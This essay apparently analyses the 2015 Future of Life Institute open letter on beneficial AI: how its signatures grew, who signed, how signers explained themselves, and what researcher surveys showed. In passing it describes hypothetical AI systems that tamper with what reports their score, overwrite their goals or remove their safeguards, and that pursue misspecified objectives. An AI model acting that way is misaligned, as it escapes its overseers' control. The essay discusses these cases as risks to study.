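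Growth had slowed sharply by the spring of 2015. More than half of today's signatories had signed within eleven weeks of the letter's release. Over the next ten months or so, it gained about 2,000 signatures, roughly six a day.

The apparent recovery in the winter of 2015–16 may not be real. If the magazine's editor used a figure that was already several months old, the 2,000 signatures could have arrived at a fairly even pace. Nothing in the record settles this. An average of six a day over the whole period is safer than either figure in the table.

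### Why FLI's page shows two totals and a late date

The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter has a counter near the title showing 11,251 signatures, but a sentence above the names reads "To date, the open letter has been signed by over 8,000 people". Another copy of the page has the sentence but no counter. The sentence has to be edited by hand, and it matches the figure that Russell and his co-authors used in February 2016, so the institute probably hasn't updated it since about then. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who quotes "over 8,000" as the final total is using a figure about ten years old.

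The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates its web pages, not the figures on them. The page's date, 28 October 2015, therefore doesn't show that the letter already had over 8,000 signatures that month, before the magazine came out in December with a figure of nearly 7,000. In its index of letters, FLI dates the list of signers of this letter 4 February 2016 and the list for its letter on autonomous weapons 9 February 2016, although it released both letters in 2015.

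FLI also seems to have moved the letter to a new web address during 2015. The Georgia newsletter's footnote gives a different address from the one in Russell's copy of February 2016. The October date fits a move between the two, though FLI doesn't explain it.

The index also marks the list of signers "Closed". This may only mean that the page has no signature form of its own, or it may mean that FLI stopped accepting signatures at some point. If FLI did stop, the average of less than one signature a day since 2016 combines a period of slow growth with years of no growth.

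### The first signers and the Puerto Rico meeting

People first signed by invitation, after the letter circulated at the Puerto Rico meeting and before the public had heard of it. The Future of Life Institute's booklet for the meeting has biographies of 77 people, and 65 of them are among the 112 signers on the magazine's list. The institute's conference page also places two other signers from that list, Sam Harris and JB Straubel, in Puerto Rico. That makes 67 signers who attended and 45 with no record of attending. A few people with biographies may have cancelled, which would lower the first number slightly.

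The 70 or so signers of 11 January seem to have been nearly the same group as the participants. CSER's report identifies 22 of these signers by name or position. Eighteen have biographies in the booklet, and the other four are Horvitz, Norvig, Rees and Hawking. Adding these four to the 67 participants who signed makes 71, which fits the count of "over 70". The match could still be a coincidence, because some participants may have signed a week later, and LeCun or Bengio may already have been among the 70.

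CSER's count of Google staff supports the same reading. CSER reported that "a half-dozen" people from Google had signed in addition to DeepMind's three founders. Five other Google employees who signed have biographies in the booklet: Laurent Orseau, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Ilya Sutskever, Charina Choi and Steve Crossan. Norvig brings the total to six. The magazine lists Crossan and Choi 87th and 88th, well below the DeepMind employees who had not been in Puerto Rico. If they were among CSER's half-dozen, the last part of the magazine's list contains some of the earliest signers, as its grouping of participants suggested.

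The 45 signers who apparently didn't attend include LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Kaelbling, Wooldridge, Etzioni and Wozniak. Their signatures are somewhat better evidence of the letter's appeal than those of the participants, who had spent several days discussing the subject with its organisers. FLI may well have emailed the best-known of them, but an email is easier to ignore than a sheet passed round a conference.

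Twelve people with biographies are on neither published list. Besides Sutton, McAfee and Vladeck, they are:

- three Google employees: Kent Walker, the general counsel, Betsy Masiello, a manager in public policy, and Nancy Chang, who worked on language understanding
- two academics: the economist Robin Hanson, who was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch
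- two people from finance and philanthropy: Shamil Chandaria, a partner in a hedge fund, and Howie Lempel, who investigated catastrophic risks for the charity evaluator GiveWell
- two from technology: the software developer Sean Legassick and Michele Reilly, the founder of a machine-learning company

Walker's absence may be the easiest to explain, because many readers would have taken a signature from Google's chief lawyer as the company's own, whatever he intended. None of the twelve seems to have explained their absence, and any of them may be on the full list.

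At least 65 of the 77 people with biographies (84%) signed. That rate is high, but FLI had chosen the guests and, according to Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, the priorities document was drafted with the guests' input, so it would have been strange if most of them had refused to sign.

### The web form and its checks

The form was open by the Monday after the release. George Dvorsky ended his Gizmodo report by inviting readers to add their names.

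According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page for the full list, every published signature must now pass an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. "Verified" signatures also need direct contact with the signer or a public declaration. FLI uses the same words on the page for a later letter about the digital economy, so the notice is a general one for the whole site and doesn't show what FLI did in January 2015.

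No account from 2015 describes the checks. FLI had met the participants in person, so their signatures would pass the "direct contact" test even if nobody applied it then. For the thousands who used the form, FLI may have confirmed addresses from the first day or cleaned the list when it built the new page in February 2016. FLI was a volunteer organisation in January 2015, and hundreds of signatures arrived within about a day, so it seems unlikely that it reviewed each one carefully before posting it. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that even in 2023, after false names turned up on FLI's Pause letter, FLI had to stop displaying new signatures while its vetting caught up.

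The checks also show less than the word "verified" suggests. An email check shows that somebody reads messages at an address, but not that the person is a professor or that the name is real. A duplicate filter will catch a repeated address but may miss someone who signs from both work and personal accounts. Staff would probably notice a celebrity's name, but an invented, ordinary name would attract no attention.

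### Who the later thousands were

The editor's note in *AI Magazine* gives the best description of the mass of signers. The editor wrote that they included "many AAAI Fellows", members whom the society honours for their contributions to AI. He also listed the occupations signers gave for themselves, including computer scientists, engineers, developers, statisticians and physicists, as well as teachers, students, artists, filmmakers, journalists, health-care professionals, "innovators" and "futurists".

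The note gives no numbers, so its list doesn't show what share of the signers were computer scientists. "Many" fellows could mean a few dozen. The conference booklet alone identifies four of the published signers as fellows (Mitchell, Parkes, Russell and Selman). A society's journal also had good reason to mention fellows first.

News of the letter reached people far outside the field, partly through a popular-science Facebook page with almost 20 million followers. On an online forum whose members had worried about AI for years, one member asked whether FLI wanted as many signatures as possible. He feared that a rush of eager enthusiasts would put off the "serious people" who were finally paying attention. Another member replied that he recognised very few names after the first few pages of the list, so the forum's members would go unnoticed among the many more ordinary supporters.

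His reply was sensible, and the growth in the total supports it, since a few hundred enthusiasts would hardly matter among 6,000 signatories. But if he was right, they were harmless only because the list was already no longer a list of experts.

Reporters often missed this change. CIO described the signers as "more than 1000 technologists and researchers", although people could sign without being either. The University of Washington wrote of "hundreds of other researchers". In April 2015, Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* carried a reader's summary saying that thousands had signed since Russell, "including leading artificial intelligence researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft". Most of the researchers at Google and Microsoft were not among those later thousands. Norvig and Horvitz had signed by the day of the release, when the total was about 70, so the summary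 described the later signers by the reputation of a much smaller early group.

### What the total measures

The total is a reasonable measure of how many people heard about the letter and cared enough to sign it. It rose quickly while newspapers were covering the story and slowed within a few months. It is a poor measure of concern about AI, which grew greatly over the following decade while the letter gained about 3,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's site lists 31,810 signatures for its 2023 Pause letter. People who became worried about AI that year had a newer letter to sign, and the old one may no longer have been accepting signatures.

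The total also doesn't measure agreement, because people who read the letter and disagreed had no way to record that on the form. The University of Georgia polled its AI students, staff and alumni for the same newsletter that reported 6,000 signatures. About a third of the roughly 70 respondents thought research into AI's possible negative effects was not worth funding.

To estimate how many AI researchers signed, someone would have to draw a random sample from the full list and look up each person. Even then, it would be hard to interpret the signatures of people who signed after reading the news. Some of them must have been endorsing what they had read in a headline. CIO's subheading, for example, presented the letter as a response to worries about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase that does not appear in the letter.

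## How signers explained their signatures in 2015 and 2016

Of the 113 people on the published lists, only about a dozen seem to have talked publicly about the letter before the end of 2016. Many more gave opinions about AI in general, because reporters tended to ask whether superintelligence was dangerous and seldom asked why they had signed. Those opinions are weaker evidence of their motives. The letter doesn't mention superintelligence, so a researcher who dismissed that danger in an interview could still have had other reasons to sign. LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni, whom sceptical writers liked to quote, belong to this group.

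Hassabis, Suleyman and Booch don't seem to have explained their signatures in either year. The University of Washington announced Weld's signature without quoting him.

### Calming the public

Selman, who had contributed to both the letter and the priorities document, gave one of the first explanations. Popular Science interviewed him the week the letter was released and reported that he saw its purpose as calming the hysteria journalists were spreading and raising more immediate concerns. He complained that the press always went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over. People could worry about superintelligence, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us".

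He worried instead about systems that pursue a goal too aggressively. The magazine gave the example of a mortgage lender's program that digs so deep into an applicant's data that it invades the applicant's privacy and perhaps breaks the law. Selman said companies often give such programs broad goals, so it was reasonable for researchers to work on preventing programs from reaching their goals in unexpected ways. This is a fair interpretation of "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to clean it up again also reaches its goal in a way nobody expected.

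Selman doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, because in many hard problems each extra variable multiplies the number of possibilities a program has to check. If every variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. A system that gave itself more computing power might therefore gain much less than people expect. He did think machines would match humans at some abilities, such as speech and vision, within 10 or 20 years. He also didn't rule out superintelligence, and thought "a few people" should study it, much as a few physicists calculate what a cosmic catastrophe would do.

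Selman's account better explains what the drafters left out of the letter than what they included. The letter contains nothing frightening, as he would have wanted, but it doesn't mention the press or tell the public to stop worrying. His "us" also can't include every signer, since Russell, Bostrom and Musk had signed.

Krakovna told the same magazine that FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". The reports alarmed her because they dealt almost exclusively with superintelligence. She probably feared that the headlines would embarrass the researchers who had signed and make them less willing to work with FLI again. She is unlikely to have thought superintelligence unimportant, since she had co-founded an organisation concerned with existential risk. On her account, the names mattered as much as the text, because researchers showed by signing that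 they cared about the effects of their work.

Dileep George of Vicarious also wanted to reassure the public, but he described the letter differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World 'Thrive'*, George (2016) wrote that his company had "contributed to an open letter and research document" on areas that could help on the way to human-level AI, such as legal frameworks for autonomous vehicles and verification algorithms. Fortune ran the article on 26 January 2016, but George probably wrote it in 2015, since the World Economic Forum had already published it and he dated the letter to "earlier in the year".

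For George, the letter and its attachment set out useful steps towards what his company was trying to build. The letter never mentions human-level AI as a goal, but it recommends making AI beneficial as well as more capable, which a company with George's ambitions could happily accept.

George also argued against the disaster stories, such as one in which a robot asked to dry up a spill goes on to dry up the oceans. He thought it very unlikely that a robot could be clever enough to find a way to do this without being clever enough to understand why it would be a problem. In his view, researchers had to achieve common sense in machines before they could reach even the first level of real AI.

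This argument is weakest in its step from understanding to caring. A machine could know that people would object and still carry on, if its designers had built it to pursue the instruction rather than the intention behind it. George could reply that designers able to give a robot that much understanding would also know how to make it act on that understanding. That may be right, but it is a claim about what future engineers will manage to do, and the letter recommends research on that problem.

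### Musk, Russell and Bostrom on control

On 15 January, four days after the letter's release, Musk announced a gift to FLI and summarized the letter. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted him as saying that leading researchers considered "AI safety" important and that he shared their opinion. The word "safety" does not occur in the letter. It is a reasonable short version of "robust" but covers less of "beneficial". A system that worked without accidents and put half the population out of work would be safe in the ordinary sense, but the economists who signed would still have wanted to study it.

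Although Musk had signed the letter, he talked about it as an outsider accepting what experts had said. This is a sensible way for a non-researcher to use it, provided the experts did say what he attributed to them.

In the video announcing the gift, he went much further than they had. He said that some of the possible outcomes were severe and that there were scenarios "where recovery of human civilization does not occur". The letter describes no such existential risk. Popular Science, which had just published Selman's reassurances, added an update conceding that it had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence. Within a week, two prominent signers had given nearly opposite accounts of the four-paragraph letter.

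Russell's views bear more directly on the letter's wording because he helped write it. He gave his fullest interview on the subject in March 2015, and Quanta Magazine published it on 21 April. He didn't discuss the letter, but he talked at length about the problem behind its "must".

He wanted researchers to build AI that was "provably aligned" with human values, a phrase he admitted was deliberately provocative. The argument for danger that he found most convincing was that someone would build a system extremely good at optimising a function that wasn't quite right. He cited Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them. He also imagined a household robot that finds no food in the fridge, sees that the children are hungry and puts the cat in the oven.

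These accidents differ enormously in scale, but in both the designers make the same mistake of leaving something people care about out of the goal. The designers of the mortgage program that worried Selman make it too. Russell could therefore cover the nearest and the most distant problems in one short clause without, from his point of view, being vague.

As a remedy, he proposed inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and learns which behaviour raises it. In the inverse version, the program watches a person's behaviour and infers what score that person is trying to raise. A robot that sees its owner stumble out of bed, grind some brown beans in a noisy machine and then look happy should conclude that the owner values coffee in the morning.

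Russell also made a commercial argument that a signer indifferent to superintelligence could accept. He argued that if one or two robots cooked the family pet, people would stop buying robots, so companies had a huge incentive to get robots' values right. But he said he didn't know yet whether a much more intelligent robot built the same way as a well-behaved one would also behave well, or whether its makers would need to keep improving its values.

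He was much more pessimistic than the letter he helped to draft. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post, quotes him writing that capable machines with the wrong values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems". He and Musk both endorsed a weaker statement than they believed, presumably because they wanted other people to endorse it too.

Bostrom doesn't seem to have said publicly why he signed. According to Siegel (2015), in *Oxford Prof. Nick Bostrom wants companies like Google and Facebook to help*, he told MIT Technology Review in April 2015 that large technology companies were listening to his warnings. Signatures from people at Google, Facebook and Microsoft may have encouraged him, although the letter did not commit any of these companies. His reasons are easy to guess, since the long-term half of the priorities document covers some of the same topics as his book.

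### Signers who gave both kinds of reason

Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest explanation of a signature. Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, published by the Oxford Martin School on 22 January, admitted that the request might seem odd, since nobody in their right mind wants harmful AI. He answered that engineers usually call a system useful if it performs a task well. A translation program can translate cheaply and accurately, yet still put translators out of work or mislead people who trust it too much. Learning algorithms can absorb discriminatory assumptions that nobody can see. Performing a task well therefore doesn't guarantee a good effect on the world, and he thought engineers would need a lot of help from other disciplines to address this.

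This closely follows the letter's contrast between making AI more capable and maximising its benefit. Sandberg then went beyond the letter, arguing that the most serious risks would come from very intelligent systems further in the future, because such systems make goals easier to achieve without ensuring that people or machines pursue sane or moral ones. He wrote that one of the main reasons for the letter was how little effort had gone into controlling complex and possibly self-improving technology.

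Sandberg added that the letter "makes sense even if one doesn't worry about superintelligence or existential risk". He worked on these risks professionally, and a letter proving that his colleagues in AI shared his worries would have been useful to him, so he had good reason to claim that this one did. His remark is therefore some of the best evidence that signers at the time knew the text did not require a belief in superintelligence.

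In The Conversation that January, Toby Walsh also disclosed that he was an early signer. He explained that "robust" applied to the behaviour of systems and "beneficial" to humans. His example of beneficial AI was a system that made society more prosperous, including the people it put out of work.

Walsh did not expect dangerous AI soon. He wrote that researchers had been saying for 30 or 40 years that it was 30 or 40 years away, and that he would still give the same answer. The human brain runs on 20 watts, and he thought reproducing what it does would probably take significant advances. He considered climate change and the financial crisis more urgent. But he wanted debates on autonomous weapons and unemployment to begin immediately, and he was organising one on weapons for AAAI's conference later that month.

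Walsh introduced the letter as a response to the fears that Hawking and Musk had expressed. That may be how it came about, but the letter itself describes the research as timely because AI is making progress. It also cites the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which met years before either man's warnings of 2014.

Dietterich and Horvitz, the second and third names on the list, published a short joint article in late January. They wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction, but they took three risks seriously: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system does damage by carrying out an instruction literally. They said researchers were already working on all three but needed to do more.

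Their article asked for more than the letter did. It called on government agencies and philanthropists to fund the research, whereas the letter addresses nobody in particular. Although these two signers, among the most senior, were dismissive about doomsday, they were stricter than the letter on ordinary engineering. They wrote that people must not put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems until there was a high degree of assurance that it would behave properly, a condition the letter does not set.

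Readers soon disagreed about what the article meant. A member of an online forum presented it as playing down existential risk, with a quotation that stopped mid-paragraph. Another member objected that the rest of the paragraph, which called for greater efforts, changed the meaning, and asked for a correction. The first replied that the two men did make the remark about science fiction. Both were right, and a collection of short quotations from signers will tend to cause the same disagreement.

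Ryan Calo, a lawyer who had contributed substantially to the priorities document, had different concerns. He discussed the letter on the radio programme Marketplace Tech in early February. According to Robohub's *A responsible approach to artificial intelligence* (2015), he wanted algorithms that don't inadvertently "disrupt our values" or discriminate against disadvantaged people and people of colour. His worry shows that the meaning of the letter's best-known clause depends on who "we" are. A lender's program that rejects black applicants because this raises profits may be doing what the lender wants, so to object to it on the letter's terms, Calo would have to rely on the word "beneficial".

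Bengio doesn't seem to have discussed the letter in these two years, but Knight (2016) asked him about Musk's warnings in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview of 29 January 2016 for MIT Technology Review. Bengio rejected the idea that AI could start to improve itself and escape control. He said machine learning was slow and painstaking, with programs taking in millions of examples and improving slowly, in very specialised ways. He also said the machines were so dumb that he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity".

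Knight then asked whether it was still important to think about the consequences. "Absolutely," Bengio said. He was more worried about misuse, such as bad military applications and advertising clever enough to manipulate people, and about the many people who might lose their jobs. He wanted society to agree on a collective response. The letter covers both whether AI benefits society and whether people can control it. Bengio's worry was much more about the first, since an advertising system that manipulates people successfully does what its owner wants.

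### LeCun, Etzioni and Muehlhauser

LeCun talked about AI risk more than once in this period but seems never to have explained his signature. He told Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) that Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". In an answer to the same interviewer, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he said that most people who ask what would stop a superintelligent machine from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists.

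Russell, who was both, asked nearly the same question that spring when he wondered whether anyone could prove that a system would never overwrite the goals its makers had given it. He thought the proof would be relatively easy for DeepMind's program that played Atari games, since it could act only inside the game. It would be much harder for a machine that could act in the physical world, and so tamper with whatever reported its score.

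LeCun gave his most detailed opinion in a Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduced on 13 February. He wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He thought engineers would have to make many stupid mistakes and ignore safety altogether for robots to take over the world. He compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that the driver can't turn off.

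LeCun then proposed that if someone did build a malevolent general AI, others could build a specialised AI solely to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the specialised AI would win, because the general AI would also have to spend resources on taking over the world. He labelled the whole post as not entirely serious. Muehlhauser assumed that the label applied to this proposal and not to the claims about risk, because LeCun had made those before, so he answered only the claims.

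Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI when he signed the letter and had since left, agreed that any danger was probably decades away and said that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along. He also said that the people he knew feared machines that do harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and that none of them worried about malevolent machines.

He quoted Russell to explain how. When a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, because it will sacrifice any amount of what the objective leaves out for even a tiny gain. Suppose a program runs a factory and its objective includes only output and cost. If dumping waste in the river saves a penny, the program will dump it, without any malice, because the river isn't in its objective.

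This answers the claim about malevolence well, but it only partly answers LeCun. He could say that leaving the river out is one of the stupid mistakes he had in mind, and that competent engineers would notice it long before the program ran anything important. He and Muehlhauser disagreed about how easy such mistakes are to make and how hard they are to catch. LeCun's car example suggests that engineers would have to be reckless to make them, while Russell's examples suggest that an ordinary omission would be enough, since nobody can list everything people care about.

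The letter recommends research on making systems do what people want, without taking a side on how difficult this will be. LeCun's confidence that nobody would build a car without brakes depends on engineers who work on brakes, so his post doesn't conflict with his signature. But the post wasn't about the letter, and it would be a mistake to treat it as his reason for signing.

Etzioni made his best-known remarks before the letter, in a December 2014 article answering Hawking and Musk, which the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* excerpted. He wrote that people who feared AI confused intelligence with autonomy, and that expecting AI to start acting for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He also argued that if unjustified fears led people to constrain AI, they might lose advances that could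 save lives.

A few weeks later he signed the letter alongside both men. He had no reason not to, because it contains no proposal to constrain AI and no mention of machines with purposes of their own. He hadn't changed his mind, and in 2016 he used his own survey to argue in MIT Technology Review that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. Russell, who had also signed the letter, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

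### Tegmark's common ground

Tegmark had wanted a text that people on both sides of such arguments could sign, and his own comments in 2015 took the same approach. When he announced Musk's gift in January, he said that he loved technology "because it's what's made 2015 better than the stone age". That summer, as FLI awarded its first research grants, he was asked about killer robots in films. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quoted him as saying that the danger of the Terminator scenario was "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

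Either Selman or Bostrom could have made that remark. Selman would have taken "the real issues" to mean programs that break the law by accident, while Bostrom would have taken it to mean a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. The letter also allows different interpretations. It recommends research on "increasingly capable AI systems" without specifying how capable they will become, so each signer could imagine the systems he thought likely.

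This let LeCun and Yudkowsky sign the same letter, which they would have been unlikely to do if FLI had asked them to agree on a forecast. But it also let signers read claims into the letter that it didn't make, as Tilli did in Slate and Dvorsky did in Gizmodo. A signer's explanation is good evidence of what that person meant, but weak evidence of what anyone else agreed to.

### The dispute over what the names proved

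Journalists and bloggers soon used signers as evidence of what AI researchers believed about superintelligence. Popular Science had argued in January that researchers who were extremely concerned about it were "in the extreme minority". It repeated the argument after Bill Gates sided with Musk, and again in its March issue, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*.

The magazine's evidence came mostly from interviews with LeCun, Bengio, George and Phoenix. George said the field was "a long way away" from building anything that should concern the public, and that researchers had a duty to explain the difference between Hollywood and reality. According to the magazine's summary of Phoenix's answer, Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. Bengio said his colleagues worried about fear-mongering, which could confuse the public, drive away students and investors,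 and lead "crazy people" who believed the claims to attack researchers.

The writer, Erik Sofge, said he had picked these people for their work on machine learning and deep learning, not for their published opinions. This partly answers the charge that he chose only sceptics. But four people from one branch of the field, two of them from the same start-up, can't show how large the worried minority was. Legg also worked on machine learning, and he would have given different answers.

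All four interviewees are on the letter's published list of signers. Sofge had accurately described the letter as "a pretty bloodless affair", and the interviews were consistent with that. They should have been awkward for reporters who had presented the letter as a warning to mankind, because some of its most prominent signers were telling interviewers that they weren't frightened.

In May 2015 the technologist Ramez Naam made a similar case on Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted four people who were: Etzioni, LeCun, Andrew Ng and Michael Littman of Brown University. He didn't mention that Etzioni and LeCun had signed the letter. Much of his argument was about sentience. He wrote that nobody wants a self-driving car with its own opinions, so there was little reason to build one. This is true, but the letter's definition of intelligence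 doesn't involve sentience, and a car can take its passengers to the wrong place without being sentient.

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He thought Naam and Popular Science had picked the same few sceptics, and he listed distinguished researchers who did worry. He required a strong record in AI and several strong statements about extreme risk or a coming singularity. Ten living researchers met his standard, and he added Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s.

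Russell, Legg, Omohundro, Shanahan and Davison, five of the ten, are on the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter. Legg had said that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s and that the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Davison had written on his website that he took the idea of a singularity very seriously and was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp". The other five, including Sutton, are not on the page, although Sutton had told the Puerto Rico meeting that future AIs "will not be under our control". Whether a researcher appeared among the prominent signers was evidently not a reliable sign of how worried they were.

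Alexander mentioned the letter only in his entry on Legg, where he wrote that DeepMind's three founders had all signed FLI's "petition on AI risks". That description is inaccurate, since the text contains no mention of risk and no petition to anyone. If signing showed concern about superintelligence, LeCun and Etzioni would belong on Alexander's list as well as on Naam's. Alexander gave better evidence about DeepMind in the same sentence. The founders had agreed to join Google on condition that it set up an ethics board for AI, a demand that might cost their new employer money.

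Naam and Alexander each chose people they already knew to hold a certain view, so neither could estimate how common that view was. Russell believed that public statements understated the concern. He reported that senior researchers who had never expressed worry in public were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue seriously. He may well have been right, but people who agreed with him were more likely to confide in him.

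The two sides were closer than their lists suggested. Alexander thought the sceptics kept making two points: that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both, and said the leaders of the movement to reduce AI risk did too. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether to start work on the long-term problem at once. Selman wanted a few people to do so and Russell wanted many more, but the letter they both signed gives no number.

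In December, Russell and Tegmark made the largest claim about the signatures. Replying to the charge that promoters of beneficial AI were Luddites, they wrote that "thousands of AI researchers" had endorsed the agenda in two open letters, the January one and another that summer against autonomous weapons. This was a fair answer, because people who build AI for a living are unlikely to be hostile to it. But nobody had published a count of the researchers among the January letter's signers, and neither letter's signers had endorsed everything Russell and Tegmark were defending, which included the case for starting long-term safety research decades before anyone needed it.

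## What surveys and interviews show about signers and their field

The list of signers includes only people who agreed to the letter, or at least filled in the form, so it can't show how many AI researchers would have refused. Estimating that requires choosing a group of researchers and then asking all of them.

Self-selected groups can differ greatly from the field. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, asked them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same question before the event began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because the wording and answer format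 differed slightly and AI had advanced for two more years. The people who used FLI's web form had selected themselves in much the same way.

Vincent Müller, Nick Bostrom, Oren Etzioni, Katja Grace, Owain Evans and Toby Walsh, who all signed the letter, conducted several of the best-known surveys of AI researchers. They disagreed about what the answers meant.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

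Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, before FLI existed, and published a short version of the results in 2014 and the full account in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The questionnaire covered when such a machine would exist, how soon superintelligence would follow, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. For the last question, each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

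| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 35% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 21% |
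| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 31% |

The overall figure of 31% depends heavily on who answered. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, whose participants gave 115 of the 170 answers. The members of the Greek association and the most-cited authors, most of whom had no connection with Müller or Bostrom, put the chance of a bad outcome at about a fifth. Probably slightly fewer than 170 people answered, because they counted anyone in two groups twice.

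In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh complained that only 29 of the poll's 170 respondents were leading experts. Scott Alexander, who cited the poll in a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, acknowledged that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to reply.

Even so, the most-cited authors' answers were roughly in line with the letter, which calls the benefits huge and mentions pitfalls. On average they gave the two good outcomes a 60% probability and the two bad ones 21%. But Müller and Bostrom didn't ask whether there should be more research on the pitfalls, so their poll can't show how many of these authors would have supported the letter's recommendation.

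Older polls show that the field had disagreed about these questions for decades. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In 2006 James Moor, who later signed the letter, helped organise a conference at Dartmouth whose participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who voted, 41% said never and 41% said in more than 50 years.

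### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In March 2016 Etzioni tried to test Müller and Bostrom's results by asking fellows of AAAI one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" He defined superintelligence as intelligence well above that of the best human brains in practically every field. Of the respondents, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

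Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had asked only about dates and then drawn a conclusion about danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so by Etzioni's reasoning he saw no threat. They added that Etzioni could as easily have written the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. That implies that the other 25% answered "never" and only 7.5% expected it within 25 years.

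They also thought Etzioni had missed the argument of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. He argued that people should start work on controlling superintelligent machines long before anyone could build one. He thought the medians in his own surveys put too little probability on late dates. A poll in which most experts expect a late date therefore doesn't count against his argument.

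Dafoe and Russell pointed to the most-cited authors in the earlier poll for evidence about danger. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. This was the right question to ask, but only 29 people replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15.

Dafoe and Russell disagreed with Etzioni about whether a danger more than 25 years away is a reason to act now. They compared it with climate change, which nobody proposes to ignore just because the worst effects are decades away. Etzioni could reasonably answer that climate scientists know what they are trying to prevent, whereas researchers in 2016 could only guess what a superintelligent machine would look like. A poll about when superintelligence will arrive can't settle when to start acting.

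Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said his article's key point was that scientists should assess the risk of AI using data. He didn't respond to the objection that his data were about something else. The exchange gave neither him nor Russell a reason to withdraw his signature from the January letter, which even a fellow who answered "never" could have signed.

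Walsh suspected that experts who weren't working on general intelligence would forecast more cautiously than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and his survey supported this. The median AI expert gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and the median roboticist said 2065. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, and the median among the most-cited authors they surveyed was 2050.

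### What machine-learning researchers wanted in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) includes the survey question that most closely matches the letter's request. The survey team contacted 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016. To keep people with strong views from dominating, the team left the survey's subject out of the invitation, promised confidentiality, offered payment and kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes.

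They asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research", which they defined as research on minimising the potential risks of AI, as distinct from research on its capabilities. Of those who answered, 12% chose "much more", 35% "more", 41% "about the same as it is now", 6% "less" and 5% "much less". The paper reports that 48% wanted more and 12% wanted less, totals that differ from the sums of these figures because of rounding.

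The letter recommended "expanded research", meaning more than was being done at the time. About sixteen months after its release, roughly half of the machine-learning authors who responded to a survey agreed with something close to this main recommendation, and about one in eight wanted the opposite.

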